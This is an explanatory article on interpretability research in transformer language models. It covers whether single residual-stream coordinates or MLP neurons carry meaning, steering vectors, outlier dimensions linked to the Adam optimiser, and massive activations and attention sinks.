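# Meaning in single activation dimensions, and the limits of fine-grained steering

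## Activation vectors, coordinates, neurons and steering

A language model predicts text one small piece at a time. It turns each piece of the text into a long list of numbers and revises that list many times before making a prediction. Training determines what the lists contain, so no engineer assigns a particular number to grammar or politeness. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, try to find out what the numbers stand for. Others change the numbers while the model is running to change what it writes, a technique called activation steering. Both groups need to know whether a single number stands for something a person could name, and how precisely a person can control the model by changing one number or a chosen combination.

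### One token through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a learned vector (a list of *d* numbers) for each. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a further vector of *d* numbers and adds it on, so that, in the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, layer *i* performs

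r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the token's vector after layer *i*, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is what attention adds and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer a final matrix converts the sum into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the next token.

The running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding the result of another matrix multiplication. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

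An activation vector is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one point in this process. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, *d* is 896 and there are 24 layers, so a prompt of a hundred tokens produces more than two million residual-stream numbers. In large models, *d* is in the thousands or tens of thousands.

### What an MLP neuron adds

An MLP layer consists of several thousand neurons, typically more than the stream has coordinates, that work side by side. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the design that Llama, Qwen and many other models use. Each neuron has three fixed vectors of length *d*: two for reading and one for writing. To read, the neuron takes the dot product of the stream with each of its reading vectors, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding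 up the products. (The layer first rescales the stream to a standard size.) One of the two results goes through a curve called Swish, which flattens strongly negative values to nearly zero and leaves large positive values almost unchanged. The neuron multiplies the outcome by the other result:

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

This number *a* is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds *a* times its third vector, w_out, to the stream. This output vector is one column of the down-projection matrix and stays fixed while *a* varies with the text. Since *a* can be negative, the neuron adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others.

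A neuron's activation is therefore one number, but its effect on the stream is a direction, because it generally moves all *d* entries at once in fixed proportions. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) uses this property in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, where 4,864 neurons write into 896 entries. Raising neuron 832 by a fixed amount at every token has exactly the same effect as adding that multiple of its output vector to the layer's output. Moving the stream by 12% of a typical residual vector's length requires raising the neuron's activation by 37.4, far above its average of 0.27 on a set of philosophical sentences.

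The literature does not distinguish its terms very well. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) steer an MLP neuron, one of 9,216 in its layer, and call it a coordinate. Changing this neuron's activation adds a multiple of a whole down-projection column to the residual stream, so their result leaves open whether a single coordinate of the residual stream means anything. Earlier comparisons of neurons with other units involved a similar confusion. According to Arora and colleagues, these comparisons used the MLP's output, whose *d* entries correspond to those of the residual stream, instead of the activations before the down-projection.

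### Coordinates, directions and features

A coordinate is one entry of an activation vector, normally of the residual stream. A direction is a fixed combination of coordinates, written as a vector *w*, and reading it means taking the dot product w · h with the activation vector *h*. Every coordinate is also a direction, with a 1 in that coordinate's place and zeros elsewhere. The output vector of an MLP neuron is a direction too.

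A feature is a property of the input, or of the coming output, that the model represents and uses. The word is hard to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions without committing to any, but prefers one on which a feature is roughly what a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to. In the paper's account, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by how strongly it is present. The idea that concepts are directions is itself a hypothesis. On this account, a model can also store more features than it has coordinates by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

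A made-up stream with three coordinates shows why it matters where we look for a feature. Suppose the feature is "this sentence is in French", and the model produces these vectors for three French sentences and their English translations.

| Sentence | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Reading along (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French 1 | 5 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| French 2 | −4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
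| French 3 | 2 | 5 | −4 | 3 |
| English 1 | 4 | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| English 2 | −5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| English 3 | 1 | 4 | −5 | 0 |

Along the direction (1, 1, 1), the feature is easy to detect, with a value of 3 for French and 0 for English. In any single coordinate, it is almost undetectable. The French values there are −4, 2 and 5 and the English ones are −5, 1 and 4, so no cut-off sorts more than four of the six sentences correctly, when guessing would give three. Each coordinate is higher by 1 on average in French, but other differences between the sentences cause much larger variation. The feature's effect on each coordinate gets smaller as the number of coordinates grows. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) expect a feature along an arbitrary direction to put about 1/√d of its size into each coordinate, or about 3% for *d* = 896.

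### Steering and the difference of means

Steering adds a fixed vector to the stream at a chosen layer while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Here *v* is the steering vector, and the steering strength α is a number that the experimenter sets. A negative α pushes the activations in the direction opposite to *v*. Steering doesn't change the model's weights.

The usual way to find *v* is to subtract averages. In the table, the average French vector is (1, 1, 1) and the average English vector is (0, 0, 0), so the difference is (1, 1, 1), and adding it to English 1 gives exactly the vector of French 1. On a real model the recipe takes a few more steps. Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *CBMAS*, applied it to reassurance in GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model:

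1. Write a prompt that contains a message, such as "I'm worried I might fail my exam", followed by a reassuring reply labelled A and a cold one labelled B. Make two copies, one ending with the choice of A and the other with the choice of B.
2. Run both copies through the model and record the activation vector at the last token, at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second vector from the first. Much of what the copies have in common, such as the topic of exams, cancels out.
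4. Do the same for many other messages and average the differences. The average is *v*.
5. While the model processes a new prompt, add αv at that layer.

The oldest version of the method, Activation Addition, stops after the third step and uses a single pair. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), it also adds the vector at every token the model generates, whereas Activation Addition adds it at one position. The prompts don't have to be matched in pairs. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the general formula as the mean activation over one set of prompts minus the mean over another. Jones used this formula to build a "philosophy" vector from eight sentences like "Is there something it is like to be me?" and eight like "The package weighs two kilograms."

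The subtraction keeps every consistent difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. Ismail and colleagues always put the reassuring reply under A, so their vector may contain "the answer is A" as well as reassurance. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) avoids this by randomising which letter goes with the behaviour. The philosophy vector has a similar weakness, because its two sets differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in whether they are philosophical.

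The value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the vectors involved (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The typical length of the residual stream varies with depth and between models, so, as *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) points out, the same α can have a small effect in one place and a large one in another. Jones therefore states strength as a percentage of the length of a typical residual vector. The raw difference between his philosophical and neutral sentences was about 4% of that length, and his main experiments used 6 to 8%. Chawla and Dhiman's standard strength was 30%. Even small percentages can harm performance. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, Jones found that 1% was the most he could add without lowering accuracy on multiplication by more than five points.

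### What would count as a meaning

A coordinate of the residual stream, an MLP neuron and a direction are different things, so we can ask separately of each whether it represents something nameable and how finely someone can control the model by changing it.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes two ways to test a description of what a neuron stands for. The observational mode checks the description against the inputs that activate the neuron, and the intervention mode checks whether the neuron has the causal effect that the description implies.

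The observational test is easy to run badly. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine an image network with a neuron for pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. If a researcher checks only the pictures that activate the neuron, "animal" looks like a perfect label, because all three show animals. Checking only the pictures that fit the label makes "dog" look perfect, because both dogs activate the neuron. To rank "pet" first, a score has to penalise both errors. One way is to divide the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either, which gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Only five of the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues examined passed their checks for labels that are too narrow or too broad. Those five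 do not include showing people the most strongly activating examples, which is perhaps the most common method.

For the intervention test in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) amplified a unit while the model continued openings such as "I think". They then gave a second language model the unit's description and three sets of texts, one from amplifying that unit and two from amplifying other randomly chosen units, and asked it to pick the set that matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Descriptions based on the inputs that activate a unit were generally better at predicting when it would be active, while descriptions based on its outputs were better at predicting what amplifying it would do.

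One of their units shows how the two sides can differ. It was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it promoted the concept of war. Together, these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither side would suggest alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. The descriptions were similar in 41 cases, different but related in 46, and had no clear connection in 13. The comparison covered only descriptions that had already passed both tests, so agreement across all units is probably lower. There is no reason to expect the two sides of an MLP neuron to match, because its reading and writing vectors are separate. Gerstner and Schütze mention the possibility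 of a neuron that detects Ireland and writes Dublin.

The stronger standard requires a description to predict both when the unit is active and what changing it does. An intervention also needs a control, because almost any large enough change to the activations will change the output. Ismail and colleagues repeated their reassurance experiment with a random vector and with one at right angles to the steering vector. The model's preference for the reassuring reply rose with α along the steering vector but stayed flat along the other two.

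Changing a coordinate can control a model's behaviour even if the coordinate does not stand for that behaviour. In the three-number example, adding 3 to the first coordinate of English 1 raises its reading along (1, 1, 1) to 3, the French value, although that coordinate does not stand for French. It also changes the reading along every other direction that uses the first coordinate. Control is more fine-grained the more it changes the intended behaviour without changing neighbouring ones. One rough indicator is the cosine between two steering vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors that point the same way. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for several values that a company might want its chatbot to follow. With the ordinary method, the vectors for integrity, compliance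 and accountability had cosines of 0.91 to 0.94 with one another, so pushing a model towards any one of these values is very nearly the same as pushing it towards the other two.

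## Why a residual-stream coordinate should have no meaning, and why some stand out

A coordinate of the residual stream is easy to inspect because it is one number in a fixed place, but there is a mathematical reason to expect it to have no particular meaning. One can rotate the whole stream, so that every coordinate holds a different number, and adjust the weights so that the model still produces exactly the same text. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't depend on which axes the stream uses. Trained models nevertheless have a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest, and experiments since 2023 have traced much of this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

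### The rotation argument

A rotation here means any matrix Q that preserves lengths and angles, and therefore dot products, so (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h. Suppose a stream with two coordinates holds h = (3, 4), and a neuron reads it by taking the dot product with w = (1, 2), which gives 3 + 8 = 11. One rotation turns h into (5, 0) and w into (2.2, 0.4). This changes the second coordinate of h from 4 to 0, but the neuron still reads 5 × 2.2 = 11.

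The same can be done to a whole transformer:

1. Replace the starting vector *e* of every token in the vocabulary with Qe.
2. Replace every vector *w* that an attention head or MLP neuron uses to read the stream with Qw.
3. Replace every vector *u* that a layer writes to the stream with Qu.
4. Replace the vectors in the final matrix in the same way as in step 2.

The stream now holds *Qh* wherever it used to hold *h*. Since the dot products are the same, every head and neuron computes the same internal numbers, and each layer adds the rotated version of what it used to add. A sum of rotated vectors is the rotation of their sum, so the stream still holds *Qh* after every layer, and the scores for the next token don't change.

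Layers read and write the residual stream only through matrices, and those matrices can contain any numbers, so the rotated model is another setting of the same weights. If coordinate 700 stood for French in the original model, the rotated model would hold that information along a direction that mixes many coordinates, and it would work equally well. The architecture therefore gives the residual stream no privileged basis, meaning no set of axes that it treats differently from other directions.

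In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this and used it to compress models. They rotated the stream to align its coordinates with the directions in which the activations vary most, then deleted the coordinates with the least variation. This removed up to 25% of Llama-2 70B's parameters while keeping 99% of its performance on their test tasks.

### What normalisation changes

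The argument so far leaves out the rescaling before each layer reads the stream. The simplest version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a measure of its length. A rotation doesn't change the length, so the result is the same whether the rotation comes before or after the division.

LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each one, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain, and adds a learned offset. In practice, most versions of RMSNorm have gains too. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting the average singles out the direction with a 1 in every coordinate. But that direction involves all coordinates equally, so the subtraction doesn't make any one of them special.

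The gains do treat coordinates individually, but they are easy to remove from a finished model. A matrix always comes next, and multiplying coordinate 5 by 2 before a matrix has the same effect as doubling the matrix's entries for coordinate 5. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the gains into the following matrix and the subtraction of the average into the preceding one. This turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent model that can be rotated freely.

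Whether the gains can be folded into a weight matrix depends on the order of operations. *QuaRot* (2024), a method that rotates models to make them easier to compress, assumes that normalisation comes before each layer. If a model instead applied gains to a layer's output just before adding it to the stream, no matrix would come between the gains and the stream to absorb them, and the axes would keep a special role.

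### What the argument predicts

The symmetry concerns what a finished model computes. To predict what its coordinates look like, we must also assume that training is equally likely to produce any rotated version of the model. Under that assumption, each feature should point in an effectively random direction.

This is why a feature's typical share per coordinate is 1/√d, as mentioned earlier. For a feature of length 1 in a stream of 4,096 coordinates, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, and even the largest entry would usually be only about 0.06. Other features contribute to the same coordinate. If a hundred features of equal strength are present, their contributions have random signs and add up to about 10/64, ten times the typical contribution of one feature. One could then infer very little about any particular feature from the coordinate's value.

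The prediction doesn't extend to MLP neurons. Each neuron's activation passes separately through a nonlinear function, which breaks the symmetry. ReLU, the simplest such function, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). If the rotation from the earlier example is applied first, (3, −4) becomes (−1.4, −4.8), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no later matrix can recover the 3. A layer's neurons can be reordered without changing what the model computes, but they can't be mixed. They therefore have a privileged basis by design, which makes it more plausible that single neurons carry meaning but doesn't prove it.

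### Outlier dimensions and the kurtosis test

Real residual streams don't fit the prediction. Tim Dettmers had found that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. In their 2023 work on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues looked for such coordinates in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates. They ran about 131,000 tokens through it and counted the coordinates whose value ever went above 6 or below −6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outlier dimensions, or 2 to 5% of the total.

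A count like this depends on the cut-off, so they also used kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values. For numbers *x* with average μ, it is

kurtosis = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / (mean of (x − μ)²)²

Numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve) have a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis depends on fourth powers, so a single extreme value can raise it greatly. If 1,279 of 1,280 coordinates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the other is 20, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 74.

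The rotation argument also predicts a kurtosis of 3. In a space with many dimensions, the entries of a random direction look like draws from a normal distribution, and so do the entries of a sum of such directions. So if every feature points in a random direction, the entries of each activation vector should have a kurtosis of 3 on average. A kurtosis well above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, since features that line up with the axes could happen to have normally distributed values.

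Elhage and colleagues found a kurtosis far above 3. When they applied a random rotation to the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3. The extreme values therefore depend on the axes the model uses. QuaRot uses rotation to reduce these values, which otherwise disrupt rounding a model's numbers to 4 bits. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, measured the effect on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 14,476 after simple rounding and 16.6 with QuaRot.

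### Ruling out causes

Elhage and colleagues first suspected that LayerNorm caused the extreme values. They trained a model with a version of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the average and applies a single gain to all coordinates. The model performed as well as the original, and its extreme values were, if anything, slightly more pronounced.

Another suggested cause was limited numerical precision. Computers lose the smaller digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. If so, rotating a trained model should make it perform worse. Elhage and colleagues multiplied every matrix by a random rotation, as described above. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by far less than it does between two training runs with different random starting weights.

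They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one model, every layer used the same rotation, so all the weights worked in one set of axes while the stream carried information between layers in another. In the second, each read and each write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as an ordinary one, so transformers don't need special axes to work well. In both, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3.

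The first model still had extreme values, though. Elhage and colleagues rotated its activations into the axes used by the weights and found tails about as heavy as in an ordinary model. In the second model, where the layers had no axes in common, only small tails remained, mostly in the early layers. The outliers thus follow the axes in which the weights are stored, and most of the effect appears only when many layers share those axes.

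This pointed to Adam, the optimiser they had used, which treats each weight separately. They called it the strongest remaining suspect but didn't test it by training with a different optimiser.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is how fast the error changes with that weight. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and changes the weight in proportion to the first divided by the square root of the second. Adam therefore changes weights with small gradients about as much as weights with large ones.

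The direction of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), gradient descent takes a step proportional to (3, 4), but Adam's first step divides each number by its own size and is proportional to (1, 1). In the rotated axes used earlier, the same gradient is (5, 0), and Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 0). Rotating that step back gives (0.6, 0.8), which is the direction of (3, 4) rather than (1, 1).

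Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proved that Adam depends on the choice of coordinate axes and gradient descent doesn't. Singh also trained pairs of small transformers that computed exactly the same function at the start, but had their coordinates rotated relative to each other inside each attention head. Under gradient descent, the two copies stayed equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam, they differed after the first step by about 10,000 times as much as two copies that started with a tiny random difference. The experiment shows that Adam is sensitive to axes, but it doesn't show that this sensitivity produces outlier dimensions, because the rotations were inside attention heads and not in the residual stream.

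Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested that directly in *From Attention to Activation* by training 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models with different optimisers. These included RMSProp, which is similar to Adam but doesn't average the gradient over time, and SGD, which is gradient descent on random batches of text. The team also used its own optimiser, OrthoAdam, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back.

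| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

The SGD results alone leave some doubt, because SGD learns much more slowly and those models trained for eight times as long. OrthoAdam is a better control because it keeps Adam's speed and adaptive steps, and changes only the axes in which it computes those steps. With OrthoAdam, the kurtosis drops from 140 to 3 and perplexity barely changes.

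Weakening Adam's scaling by degrees provides further evidence. Adam adds a small constant to the number it divides by. Raising that constant makes the divisors more alike, which brings Adam closer to ordinary gradient descent. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), raising it from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ slowed the growth of kurtosis in a 130-million-parameter model. A lower learning rate also slowed it, as did SOAP, an optimiser that doesn't scale each weight separately in the original axes.

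### Adam is not the only cause

All five models in the table also had two architectural changes: a single gain for all coordinates and a modified softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. An ordinary softmax makes an attention head's weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, and much of the weight then goes to the first token. The modified version lets them add up to less than 1.

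OrthoAdam didn't remove the outliers without these changes. The kurtosis was 323 with an ordinary softmax, 381 with the modified softmax but a separate gain for each coordinate, and 188 with standard LayerNorm. The softmax seems to matter mainly for the first token. In longer runs, for which Kaul and colleagues reported the first token separately, OrthoAdam with an ordinary softmax reduced the kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 on later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 on the first.

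The result for the gains is compatible with the fact that they can be folded into the next matrix, because folding is possible only once training is over. During training, each gain is a separate parameter tied to one coordinate, so the axes are already special before the first optimiser step. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) also points to the gains. In every model it examined, outliers that persist in particular coordinates first appeared after the first normalisation step. That measurement concerns the rescaled copy that a layer reads, so it doesn't show directly what happens in the stream.

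Results with Muon, a newer optimiser, fit the same pattern. Muon breaks each weight matrix's gradient into pairs of input and output directions and gives every pair the same strength, without scaling individual entries. Singh classes it with gradient descent as an optimiser that doesn't depend on the axes. If Adam alone caused the outliers, switching to Muon should remove them.

Park and colleagues trained six versions of their 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. They measured excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so a normal distribution has a value of 0.

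| Training setup | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the token embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 |
| Muon with Adam embeddings, plus an extra matrix next to them | 703.23 |
| Muon with Adam embeddings, plus a single gain | 66.69 |
| Muon with Adam embeddings, plus both changes | 0.04 |

The embeddings are the starting vectors that the model looks up for each token. Replacing Adam everywhere except in the embeddings made little difference. The extra matrix lets the model spread any outliers in the embeddings over many coordinates before they reach the stream. Only the combination of Muon, the extra matrix and the single gain removed the outliers, and it kept excess kurtosis close to zero in a longer run of one trillion tokens. Park and colleagues concluded that an outlier anywhere in the network spreads to the rest of it.

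This matters for current models, because training with Muon usually still involves Adam. The standard setup in *MuonIO* (2026) uses AdamW, a common variant of Adam, for the embeddings, the output matrix and the gains. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) also describes Adam-style updates for the embeddings and output matrix as common practice. Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of Muon, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). A model trained with Muon may therefore still have outlier dimensions. Changing the optimiser only for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task, also has little effect. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four tasks, higher on two, and about the same on two.

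### Special axes without a known meaning

These experiments correct the last premise of the rotation argument. The architecture may allow any set of axes, but ordinary training is biased toward the axes in which it stores the weights and gains. Some coordinates therefore stand out statistically, but this does not mean that they represent concepts.

Kurtosis can't show whether a coordinate has meaning, because it takes no account of the text. Suppose one coordinate has the value 20 on every token while the other 1,279 vary normally. The kurtosis is about 74, as in the earlier example, but the constant coordinate contains no information about the input. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates in real models were outliers whatever the input, and hypothesised that these are by-products of the optimiser that don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the text. They didn't test whether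 smaller variations within those coordinates carry information. An outlier could also be useful without representing a concept. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that large values help the model control the scale of the other coordinates through normalisation.

We also can't infer much about the other coordinates from the high kurtosis, because a few extreme values are enough to produce it for the whole vector. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, more than 95% of the coordinates were not outliers in a typical layer. These might each hold small shares of many features, as we would expect from the rotation argument, or some might line up with a feature without having unusually large values. To tell these possibilities apart, we would have to compare each coordinate's values with the text that produced them.

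## What the unusually large coordinates do

Llama-2-7B, an open model, computes millions of activations for a single text, but setting four extreme values in the residual stream to zero ruins its predictions. The coordinates that hold such values are the best candidates for having an identifiable function, and researchers have identified functions for several of them. Most of these functions concern how the network runs, regardless of what the text is about.

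### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single value that is above 100 in size and at least about 1,000 times the median size in the same layer's output. For a short sentence, each layer of Llama-2-7B outputs about 40,000 values (4,096 coordinates per token), and at most four of them are massive. They occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2.

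Unlike a massive activation, an outlier dimension is a coordinate with large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues looked for coordinates whose values exceed 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6% of tokens. They found 10 in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, none of which had massive activations. The two phenomena are less cleanly separated in other models. Kaul and colleagues describe coordinates in GPT2-Medium that are large at every position and largest at the first token.

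### How a huge value creates an attention sink

For each token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The dot products of the token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens determine how much attention weight each of those tokens gets. The head then adds a weighted mix of their values to the stream. Since the weights must add up to 1, when no token is relevant the head puts much of the weight on an uninformative one, usually the first, which is called an attention sink. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium.

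The first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. When Kaul and colleagues trained a model in which the first ten tokens could all attend to one another, the fifth token became the attention sink instead.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how massive activations help to produce the sink:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers transform it in the same way in every prompt. This turns its vector towards a direction that makes an early MLP layer write extreme values into a few coordinates. In the seven models they examined, over 98% of the vocabulary had this effect when placed first.
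2. The extreme values stay in the stream until a late layer adds values of similar size and opposite sign.
3. In between, each layer rescales the vector before reading it. Take a token with values of 2,557 and −1,507, the averages for the two largest activations in Llama-2-7B, and about 0.5 in the other 4,094 coordinates. Rescaling turns the large values into about 55 and −32 and the others into about 0.01, so almost nothing specific to the token is left.
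4. The token's key is therefore nearly the same in every prompt. In many heads, the queries of other tokens have a larger dot product with this key than with any other, so the token gets most of the weight.
5. The token's value is nearly constant too, so the head adds almost the same vector everywhere, and little information from the text.

The order in which the two phenomena appear fits this account. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama.

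A single coordinate may also help trigger the MLP layer in step 1. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that, in Llama-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 of the rescaled vector was 8.8 at the first token, while no other coordinate reached 2. When they gave the layer random vectors, putting the largest number in coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but putting it in coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. A large value in coordinate 894 mainly drives one MLP neuron, whose output vector is concentrated in the coordinates that become massive.

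A high value in coordinate 894 isn't necessary for the attention sink, so other coordinates must contribute. When Mao and colleagues overwrote this coordinate at the first token of real sentences, the token's share of attention in the next layer stayed at about 0.89 with a value of −2.5, and fell to 0.46 only with values of −7.5 or lower. This complicates their conclusion that the coordinate controls massive activations.

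### What happens without massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of medium-sized values to zero did no harm, and replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts changed accuracy by only 0.01 points. The model therefore depends on these values being large but makes almost no use of how they vary from text to text, so they work like a constant stored in the stream.

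In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare. Zeroing its four largest activations reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 63.7%. They propose that large values keep a vector away from the points where MLP neurons switch on or off, so that small changes to the input have less effect. When the four largest activations were zeroed, the share of predictions that survived small, deliberately misleading changes to the input fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. That drop is hard to interpret because a model that has lost most of its accuracy could be unstable for other reasons.

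Which coordinates take on this role is a matter of chance. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, the set stopped changing after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. The three coordinates can also compensate for one another. Partway through training, zeroing any one of them lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but zeroing all three lowered it by 0.08.

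### Functional or a by-product

Researchers disagree about whether transformers need massive activations or merely develop them because of how they are built. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reviews both positions. Some researchers argue that sinks stop the vectors of different tokens from blending together over many layers, and others argue that massive activations regulate the size of gradients during training. However, several changes to the architecture reduce massive activations with little or no loss of performance. For example, Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value that belong to no token. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as before.

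The most extensive evidence for the by-product view comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
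| Normalisation replaced by a function that bounds each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No training on predictions from short contexts | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalisation makes the largest activation seven times smaller but leaves sinks about as common. Removing short contexts from training makes sinks much rarer, while the largest activation grows tenfold. So either can occur without much of the other, and neither change raises perplexity. The gate, which lets a head reduce its output depending on the token, largely removes both sinks and large activations. This suggests that a sink is a makeshift way for a head to switch itself off. Kaul and colleagues also separated the two phenomena, using a modified softmax that cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4% but left the outlier coordinates in place.

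Vemula tested one version of the by-product view, in which massive activations arise because a single stream must serve as both the scratchpad and the answer that the final matrix reads. Vemula's model has a scratch stream, which layers can write to and erase from, and a protected stream, which they can only add to. By the end of training, the final matrix reads only the protected stream. If the hypothesis were right, that stream should have stayed free of outliers.

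In a model with 290 million parameters, the protected stream still had an outlier coordinate. Its largest coordinate was on average 7.0 times the size of the median coordinate, compared with 28.3 times in an ordinary transformer. The outlier was more concentrated on the first token, where it was 3.36 times its average size, compared with 1.01 times in the ordinary model. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream raised this ratio to 4.69.

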